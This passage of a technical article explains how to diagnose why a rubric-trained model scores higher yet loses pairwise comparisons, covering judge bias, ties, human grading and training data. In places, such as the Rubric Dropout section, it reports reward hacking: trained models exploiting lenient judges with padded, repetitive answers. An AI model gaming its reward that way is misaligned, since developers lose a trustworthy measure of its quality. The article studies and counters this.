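|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Human-written | +16.4 | −0.2 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | OnlineRubrics, previous model | +25.0 | +2.2 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | Chasing the Tail | +18.6 | +6.7 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | Edited-answer tests | +19.3 | +9.5 |
| *Rubric Armor* | Chasing the Tail | +12.3 | +3.0 |
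| *Rubric Armor* | Repairs after bad answers | +11.9 | +4.7 |

About half of the gain from edited-answer tests remained after controlling for length, compared with less than a tenth for OnlineRubrics. That is encouraging, but the studies used different training prompts and rubric-writing models. These differences can matter as much as the choice of method, since the method from *Chasing the Tail* gained 18.6 points in one study and 12.3 in another.

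### Missing qualities without new criteria

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to write down. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tried to reward such qualities without adding criteria in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total rubric score rose during training, scores on criteria about conciseness steadily fell. The criteria for a prompt covered as few as two of the five groups.

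To fill these gaps, the researchers used a reward model trained on preferences between whole answers. Its score partly repeats what the rubric already measures, so they removed the part that the rubric scores could predict:

$$u = \frac{v - \beta^\top a}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the overall preference score, $a$ contains the scores for the rubric's groups, and $\beta$ contains the regression weights that best predict $v$ from $a$. Dividing by $\tau$, the typical size of the remainder, puts $u$ on a standard scale. Suppose one answer has a preference score of 1.2 and a predicted score of 0.9, while another has a preference score of 0.8 and a predicted score of 0.1. The remainders are 0.3 and 0.7, so the second answer gets more credit for qualities that the rubric doesn't capture.

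Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards and averaged its Arena-Hard results over the last third of training. The model scored 67.4 with the rubric alone, 77.1 with the preference score alone, and 78.1 with the two added together. Using the remainder instead of the full preference score raised this to 79.6. Most of the improvement over the rubric therefore came from using overall preferences, and removing the overlap added about 1.5 points. They tested this method only on chat because they had no suitable preference models for science and medicine.

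The remainder also includes any bias in the reward model that is unrelated to quality. If the reward model scores responses with headings higher and no criterion mentions headings, the regression can't distinguish this bias from a real quality that the rubric omits. The method also doesn't produce a written criterion that a developer could read and reject.

### When the comparison judge is wrong

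All these methods rely on a model to decide which differences are improvements. The forced-choice experiments showed that judges can prefer an assertive tone or complex wording even when the answers are equally good. A rubric based on their comparisons can turn these preferences into criteria.

A study of programming provides direct evidence that rubrics from people and from judges would differ. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected programmers' choices between pairs of AI responses in code completion, requested edits and chat. A language model described how the responses differed, and the researchers combined its descriptions with criteria from human annotators. They used regression to estimate how strongly each criterion predicted the programmers' choices and those of 13 judges.

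Eight criteria had significantly different weights for programmers and judges. In chat, programmers preferred shorter explanations of code, while judges preferred longer ones. A rubric based on the judges' choices would therefore reward explanations that the programmers liked less. The regression shows only which features were associated with a choice, so programmers may have disliked something else about the longer explanations. Still, developers can use Mittal and colleagues' method to compare a judge's priorities with those of users before basing criteria on the judge's priorities.

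The other papers have only partial safeguards. OnlineRubrics keeps the human-written criteria and instructs o3-mini to look for gaming. Its evaluations use other models, so a preference unique to o3-mini shouldn't improve the results, but a preference those models share with o3-mini could.

*Rubrics on Trial* has stronger protection, because its judge doesn't see the proposed criterion and is told not to reward length or formatting for its own sake. When the researchers made the worse answer in a test pair longer or more heavily formatted, the rubrics generally became less accurate, but they held up better than rubrics built without the second pair. However, the same model proposes the criteria, writes the answers and compares them. If it is biased toward a confident tone, a criterion that requires one could pass both tests. If it wrongly treats carbon dioxide as the only gas that turns limewater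 milky, a criterion based on that error could pass too. The paper acknowledges that the judge may be wrong about answers it can't verify, such as complex code, and suggests running the code as a check.

*Rubric Armor* requires a specific fault in an actual answer, which a person can inspect more easily than a general preference. But a model confirms the fault, and the paper acknowledges that the model's errors can end up in the rubric.

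Rewriting a rubric also makes its later agreement with the comparison judge less informative. If a developer changes the criteria until they favour the same answers as the judge, the two will agree more often even if the judge was wrong. People or judges who had no part in the rewrite would need to compare the answers to show whether the new rubric is better.

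## Deciding whether to revise the rubric, the training data or the judge

The documented cases have different causes: a coarse scale in *TrustJudge*, a lenient judge in *OPD Before RL*, a lenient grader and incomplete rubrics in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weighted sum in the clinical-advice study, and a preference for style in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues. None of the researchers identified the training examples as the main cause.

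A developer who knows only that the trained model scores higher and loses can't tell which cause applies. Five checks can narrow it down. They are an inference from the cases, because most of these researchers studied one cause at a time, and cheap checks come before expensive ones:

1. Score the base model's answers with the same judge and rubric, on the same prompts.
2. Compare the two models' answers in both orders, and repeat the comparisons.
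3. Separate real ties from verdicts that change with the order.
4. Run the comparison with the rubric and without it.
5. Have people grade a sample of both models' answers, one criterion at a time.

### What each revision can change

The effect of a new rubric depends on how the developer trained the model. Both medical studies used reinforcement learning on rubric scores. In this method, the rubric determines what the model learns, so a better rubric can produce a better model.

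In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, so a new rubric improves only the measurement. Changing the model requires changing the examples and training it again.

Preference training teaches a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. Developers often have a judge choose, as in the *TrustJudge* experiments, and a faulty rubric then produces faulty data. Fixing the rubric helps only if the developer also rescores the old pairs with it and retrains the model.

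### Scoring the base model on the same prompts

Suppose a team tests both models on 200 prompts. The trained model averages 8.6 out of 10 and the base model 8.3. In direct comparison, the judge prefers the base model on 70 prompts and the trained model on 40, with 90 ties.

The team should first check that the 0.3-point gain is real, because errors in the software around a judge can shift average scores by more than that. Foundry (2026), one developer's log of training models to speak as US President James Madison, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model's answers to 36 prompts, and a malformed reply from the judge could count as a zero. On the raw scores, the newest model averaged 8.51 and an older one 8.80. After the developer repaired the malformed replies, the newest model led by 8.97 to 8.81. A lead of 0.16 on 36 prompts is weak evidence of improvement, but the raw scores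 could have led the developer to discard the higher-scoring model.

A judge can also fail to return a valid score on different prompts for different models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared models only on questions where all of them had valid scores. In one set of comparisons, this left 3,140 of 3,671 cases for appropriateness and 4,392 of 5,000 for coverage.

Next, the team should count how often each model's answer scored higher. Suppose the trained model's answer scored 1 point lower on 70 prompts, an average of 3.25 points higher on 40, and the same on 90. The mean gain is then

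$$\frac{40 \times 3.25 - 70 \times 1}{200} = 0.3$$

and the scores favour the base model on 70 prompts to 40, exactly as the comparisons do. The judge hasn't contradicted itself, so this result gives no reason to revise the rubric or the judge. The team has to decide whether a few large gains are worth many small losses. If the trained model scored higher on most of the prompts it lost, the team has real reversals to explain.

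Average scores on each criterion can show where the gain came from. AWS Labs' *Rubric-Based Evaluation* gives a possibly invented example of a model that explains science to students. The first fine-tuned version scored 4.1 on scientific accuracy, up from 3.2 for the base model, but its score on age appropriateness rose only from 3.4 to 3.6. A judge that gives most weight to whether a child could follow the explanation might find little improvement.

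### Wins, ties and flipped verdicts

A sign test shows whether a lead of 70 to 40 could easily be chance. It ignores the ties and treats each of the 110 decided pairs as a coin toss:

$$z = \frac{70 - 40}{\sqrt{70 + 40}} \approx 2.9$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the judge probably prefers the base model. The evaluation tool from CoreWeave, a cloud company, counts a tie as half a win, so it would report this result as 42.5% for the trained model.

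The 90 ties may include several different outcomes. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare pairs of rubric criteria in both orders to decide which is more important. The method distinguishes four outcomes: the same winner both times, no winner both times, a winner in only one order, and opposite winners. It treats the last two as signs of instability, not of equal importance. Even two neutral verdicts may only mean that the model lacked evidence.

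A team can sort pairs of answers in the same way. Suppose the judge declared a tie in both orders on 50 of the 90 pairs, named a winner in only one order on 15, and named opposite winners on 25. The judge was therefore inconsistent on 40 pairs. If a judge less sensitive to order gave 30 of those to the trained model and 10 to the base model, the count would be 80 to 70, with a z of only 0.8. The team should therefore repeat the inconsistent comparisons, or use a steadier judge, before changing anything else. Repeating them also shows how much of the inconsistency is random, as in the experiments on flip rates.

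To compare fine-grained scores, such as expected scores, with verdicts that include ties, the team also needs a minimum gap below which two scores count as equal. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) sets this threshold so that scores tie about as often as human verdicts do. In the 200-prompt example, the team could sort the score gaps by size and count the smallest 90 as ties. Both methods would then have the same number of ties, though not necessarily on the same prompts.

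The team would need a different response if the first comparison had ended 32 to 28 for the base model, with 140 ties. In that case z would be about 0.5, and the team would not have shown that either model is better. The most likely explanation would be that training improved the model too little for the judge to detect. If the true lead were this small, the team would need roughly 2,900 prompts to reach significance. Running more prompts would be worthwhile only if such a small difference would matter to users. The team should still check that most of the 140 ties hold in both orders, since an inconsistent judge could produce the same result even when the answers clearly differ.

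### Adding the rubric to the comparison

If the base model's 70-to-40 lead remains after these checks, the team can repeat the comparison with the rubric added to the judge's instructions. Everything else should stay the same, including the judge, the answers, both orders and the option of a tie.

Suppose the trained model now wins by 75 to 30, with 95 ties. The rubric probably leaves out something that made the judge choose the base model. The base model no longer wins at least 40 of its original 70 pairs, and those pairs are the best place to look for the missing quality. A reviewer can read them to find a common difference, or use a method such as Rezaei and colleagues' to turn differences into criteria.

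The verdict without the rubric may be the wrong one. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a model that judges sets of search results for Yuanbao, a Chinese AI assistant. On 2,000 pairs, the model agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Changing that rubric to match the rubric-free verdicts would have made it worse. People therefore need to compare some of the pairs on which the two verdicts differ. If they prefer the base model's answers, the rubric needs revising. If they prefer the trained model's, the judge without the rubric is probably weighing the wrong things.

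The Yuanbao study also suggests that, when revising a rubric, the penalties and detailed sub-criteria matter more than the weights. Removing the criteria that penalise faults lowered agreement by 6.5 points, and removing the detailed sub-criteria lowered it by 5.0. Giving all criteria equal weight lowered it by only 0.3, which fits the clinical-advice study, where new weights didn't help. But penalties work only if the judge can recognise the faults.

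A rubric can also contain the right criteria but combine them badly, as in the clinical-advice study. If the pairs in which the preferred response changed contain faults that the rubric penalises only lightly, the team should change how the points add up instead of writing new criteria.

Having the judge also score each answer alone, without the rubric, separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of seeing two answers at once. If these scores also favour the base model, the rubric explains the mismatch. If they favour the trained model, the judge prefers the base model only when it sees both answers, and that preference could come from a difference in style like those Tripathi and colleagues tested.

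### Human grades for each criterion

The judge may still prefer the base model when it sees the rubric during the comparison, even though it gave the trained model the higher rubric score. In that case, the criteria or the points on the scale may be unclear, the judge may have misapplied them when scoring, or the trained model may really be worse by those criteria. Human graders can distinguish these causes.

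At least two people should grade the same answers on each criterion, without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose two people grade 40 answers on "explains the reasoning clearly", and each marks about half as meeting the criterion. If they agree on only 22 answers, when random guessing would produce about 20 agreements, the criterion has no shared meaning and needs rewriting.

On another criterion, "gives the maximum daily dose", the two people agree on 38 of the 40 answers. Both find the dose in 18 answers, but the judge finds it in 30. The wording is clear enough for people, and the judge is too generous. Stricter instructions may help, as they did in *OPD Before RL*, or the team may need a better judge.

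The training data are the most likely cause only when the graders agree with each other and find that the trained model meets fewer criteria than the base model. Even expert graders can't be expected to agree perfectly.

| Result | Likely cause | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| The base model also has the higher mean score | The trained model is worse by both methods | Training data or settings, once people confirm the result |
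| Higher mean for the trained model, but lower scores on most prompts | A few large gains outweigh many small losses | Possibly the data, with more examples of the prompts that got worse |
| Verdicts often change with the order of the answers | Position bias or noise | Judge |
| Mostly stable ties, and an even split of the rest | The improvement is too small to detect | Nothing yet; test more prompts if a small gain matters |
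| Equal high scores, but a clear and stable winner in comparison | Scores are too coarse | Scale, or how the judge produces scores |
| The base model wins without the rubric and the trained model wins with it; people prefer the base model | The rubric omits something or adds up points badly | Rubric |
| The same, but people prefer the trained model | The general judge doesn't share the training goal, or favours a style | Judge's instructions, or nothing |
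| The base model wins both ways; people disagree about the criteria | Criteria or scale points are unclear | Wording of the rubric |
| The base model wins both ways; people agree, but the judge gives more credit than they do | The judge is too lenient | Judge |
| The base model wins both ways; people find the trained model worse on clear criteria | Training taught the wrong habits or too little | Training data |

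Several rows can apply at once, so a team that fixes one problem should repeat the checks.

After changing a rubric, the team also needs to test it on answers of known quality. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports both the share of correct answers that pass and the share of flawed answers that fail, because a rubric that failed every answer would catch every flaw. No batch contains two versions of the same answer, so the judge can't compare them.

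The paper compares two versions of a rubric with an exact McNemar test, which counts only the answers whose verdict changed. Suppose a revision changes the verdict on 20 flawed answers, failing 16 that previously passed and passing four that previously failed. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so the revision probably helps. If it also fails 15 correct answers that used to pass, the rubric may just have become stricter.

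### A stronger judge in place of people

Human grading is too slow to repeat throughout training, but a stronger judge can grade a sample of answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it only for these tests.

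In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between their scores grew from 29 to 44 points. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse was true for 2.5%. In the science run, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

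Both judges used the same rubrics, so a missing criterion can't explain the gap between them. Comparing the two judges therefore tests only the judge. A team can test the rubric by comparing judgments made with and without it. If the team only compares judges, it could replace its judge, see the gap close, and still have a rubric that ignores concision.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce the divergence, because it would only move that judge's whole curve up or down. This is true only if the bias adds the same number of points to every answer. Many biases depend on a feature of the answer, and training can change that feature. For example, let a judge's score be

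$$S = Q + bL$$

where $Q$ is the answer's quality, $L$ is its length in thousands of characters, and $b$ is the judge's fixed liking or dislike of length. Suppose quality stays at 60 while training lengthens the answers from 2,000 to 6,000 characters. A judge with $b = 1$ raises its score from 62 to 66. A judge with $b = -2$ lowers its score from 56 to 48. One curve rises and the other falls, although neither the judges nor the quality of the answers changed.

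The paper acknowledges elsewhere that its test can't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change along with the model's answers. It also reports that late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which makes a real decline likely. But every late science answer also reached the length limit, so length had changed in the way the example requires. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about each criterion, which leaves less room for a dislike of length than an open comparison does, but a judge can still overlook a satisfied criterion in a very long answer. Human grades for answers of similar length from before and after the peak would be better evidence.

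The paper's remedy is to leave a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. With about half the criteria removed, Sonnet's average score for the largest model late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The medical gain could easily be chance, because two runs of this method on the 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with all the criteria kept.

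### Judges that go out of date

A judge that worked well on the base model's answers may be less accurate on the trained model's. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained to judge pairs of maths answers, one correct and one incorrect, from older, weaker models. On pairs from stronger models, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge and training method.

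Training the judges on answers from the newer, stronger models raised their accuracy on those models' answers in every combination, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated examples. Stronger models' answers may also be harder to judge. On the older models' answers, judges trained on newer answers did between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on older answers. A team that trains its own judge should therefore include answers from the newly trained model in the judge's training data. Singh and colleagues tested only maths, where one answer is clearly right, and the effect could be larger or smaller on open-ended questions.

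A new judge also makes old results hard to compare with new ones. The model card for *brie llama 3b*, a hobby project, reports that a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 3B beat its baseline 91.2% of the time with a group of judges from 2025 and 78.9% with a group from 2026. If the groups judged different answers, that could explain some of the difference. A developer who changes the judge needs to evaluate both the trained model and the base model again.

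Researchers can also train a judge to be consistent. *FairJudge* (2026) trains one in three stages to follow explicit rubrics, resist known biases and give matching verdicts across different kinds of judgement. This could remove the mismatch without making the judge more accurate. For example, a judge that prefers long answers in comparison could become consistent by also giving them higher scores. A team should therefore check the new judge against human verdicts.

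### Revising the training data

If people find the trained model worse on clear criteria, the developer can add training examples, make the examples differ more clearly from the base model's habits, or remove faulty ones.

In the Foundry log, a model trained on 475 pairs of preferred and rejected answers scored 6.4 out of 10 on one category of factual questions but only 1.4 on questions designed to make Madison talk about modern things. The pairs already differed clearly in style, with no contractions in the preferred answers and an average of 5.4 in the rejected ones. The developer concluded that there were too few pairs, wrote 399 more that focused on Madison's voice, and used each new pair twice. The score on the modern-topic questions rose to 9.1.

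The new data may not explain all of that gain. The improved model averaged 7.69 across all questions on a high-end server but only 1.74 in a compressed version, and it is unclear from the log how the developer ran the earlier model. Before attributing a difference in scores to the data, a developer should make sure both models run the same way.

Later, the factual category seemed stuck at about 7.8 with two different base models and several training settings. The developer reasoned that the data were the common factor and added 225 pairs, many based on Madison's own writings. The score rose from 7.96 to 8.53. The reasoning is sound, but the rise is weak evidence that the data had been limiting the score. One earlier run had already reached 8.32 without the new pairs, and 35 of the new pairs targeted the ten test prompts with the lowest scores, so the gain could reflect training aimed at those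 prompts.

More examples of the same kind don't always help. In shorter runs, the developer doubled the number of factual examples, and the score on another factual category fell from 7.79 to 7.00. There were only 14 test prompts, so the drop could be noise.

Training examples also need to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong forum post, tested models trained to have a particular personality. The models showed that personality less when working as agents using tools than in ordinary chat. Adding more chat examples might not fix that.

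In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the contrast with the base model into the training data. They wrote a constitution for each of 11 personalities, a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and wrote the preferred answers. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers were used as the rejected ones. Each pair therefore contrasts the wanted behaviour with what the base model would write. But because the two answers come from different models, the pairs can also teach irrelevant differences, such as length.

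Maiya and colleagues then added 12,000 transcripts in which the trained model described itself or talked to a copy of itself. To test the effect, they had the base model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continue it, then used a classifier to identify the intended personality. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes, was 0.79 without the transcripts and 0.95 with them. The transcripts apparently helped the model keep its new character even after a reply in the base model's style.

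The researchers also changed the constitutions after testing early models. In this kind of training, a vague constitution produces vague examples, so the developer revises the data by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples, then trains again.

Removing faulty examples can be simple. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes early character training in which developers deleted the phrase "As an AI language model..." from datasets by hand. Factual errors are harder to find and can do more damage. One of the 11 personalities was designed to be malicious, and its training examples included many subtly wrong answers. The version of Llama trained on those examples scored 41.9% on a test of school science questions, compared with 59.2% for the original.

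A judge can help find such examples. AWS's *Evaluate generative AI models with an Amazon Nova rubric-based LLM judge* suggests using scores on single criteria to find low-quality training answers, and removing pairs so one-sided that the model learns little from them. This works only if the judge has already passed the human check. Otherwise, the filter will remove examples that the judge wrongly scores low.

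New data can also change qualities the developer didn't mean to change. *Side Effects of Character Training* tests each trained model against the other models' constitutions as well as its own. A developer can run a smaller version of this test by comparing the revised model with its base on criteria unrelated to the revision.

### When nothing needs revising

A trained model can behave as its developers intended and still lose the comparison because the judge favors different qualities. Suppose the 200 prompts came from a customer-service team that had trained its model to write short answers. A general judge may prefer the base model because it explains more. Adding concision to the judge's instructions could reverse the result, but it could also reward the trained model for leaving things out. The team should check separately whether the short answers still contain what customers need.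 If they do, and customers prefer them, the team can keep the model, the rubric and the data as they are. If the short answers often omit a necessary step, the training examples probably taught the model to cut too much.

A general judge's criteria might also leave out personality. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic model by Maiya and colleagues joked that the person must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. A judge instructed to pick the most helpful answer might well prefer a plain one. The researchers instead asked their judge which answer was more coherent given the intended traits, and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order. Their trained models usually won, but they were compared with other ways of producing the same personality, not with the original model. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written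 the preferred answers used in training, which the researchers acknowledge may be circular.

A general judge may not reward accuracy or safety either. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that judges' preferences didn't correlate with separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. The judges it tested are now old, so the finding may not hold for current ones. A team that trained for accuracy should still measure it directly before accepting a general judge's preference for the base model.

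### Amazon's judge that reports both

Amazon sells a judge, built on its Nova model, that reports a preference and scores in the same evaluation. Given a prompt and two answers, it writes weighted criteria for that prompt, scores both answers on each criterion, and names a winner or a tie. According to AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, the stated preference determines the final verdict, and the scores only help explain it. A score difference below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 indicates a close decision, and a difference above 0.2 indicates a clear one.

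In one of the company's examples, two answers explain photosynthesis. Completeness has a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and accuracy 0.2. The first answer gets 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and the second gets 5 on everything. The judge converts each grade to a scale from 0 to 1, so the first answer's weighted score is

$$0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.425$$

and the second answer's is 1. The company's post gives 0.225 for the first answer, perhaps because it averages two runs with the order swapped but prints the criteria from only one.

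Developers can drop criteria that don't suit their purpose and recalculate the result without running the judge again. A team that wanted short answers could remove completeness here and rescale the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The first answer's score would rise to 0.6, but it would still lose. On other prompts, the same change might reverse the result and show that the base model won only because its answers were longer.

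The Nova judge is less useful for detecting the original mismatch. It sees both answers when it grades them, so its scores aren't absolute. AWS also trained it to give justifications that match its scores and final decision, so some of the agreement among the three comes from that training. And because it writes its own criteria, it doesn't test the team's rubric. A team would still need to score each model's answers separately with its own rubric, and could then use the Nova judge's criteria to look for qualities the rubric leaves out.
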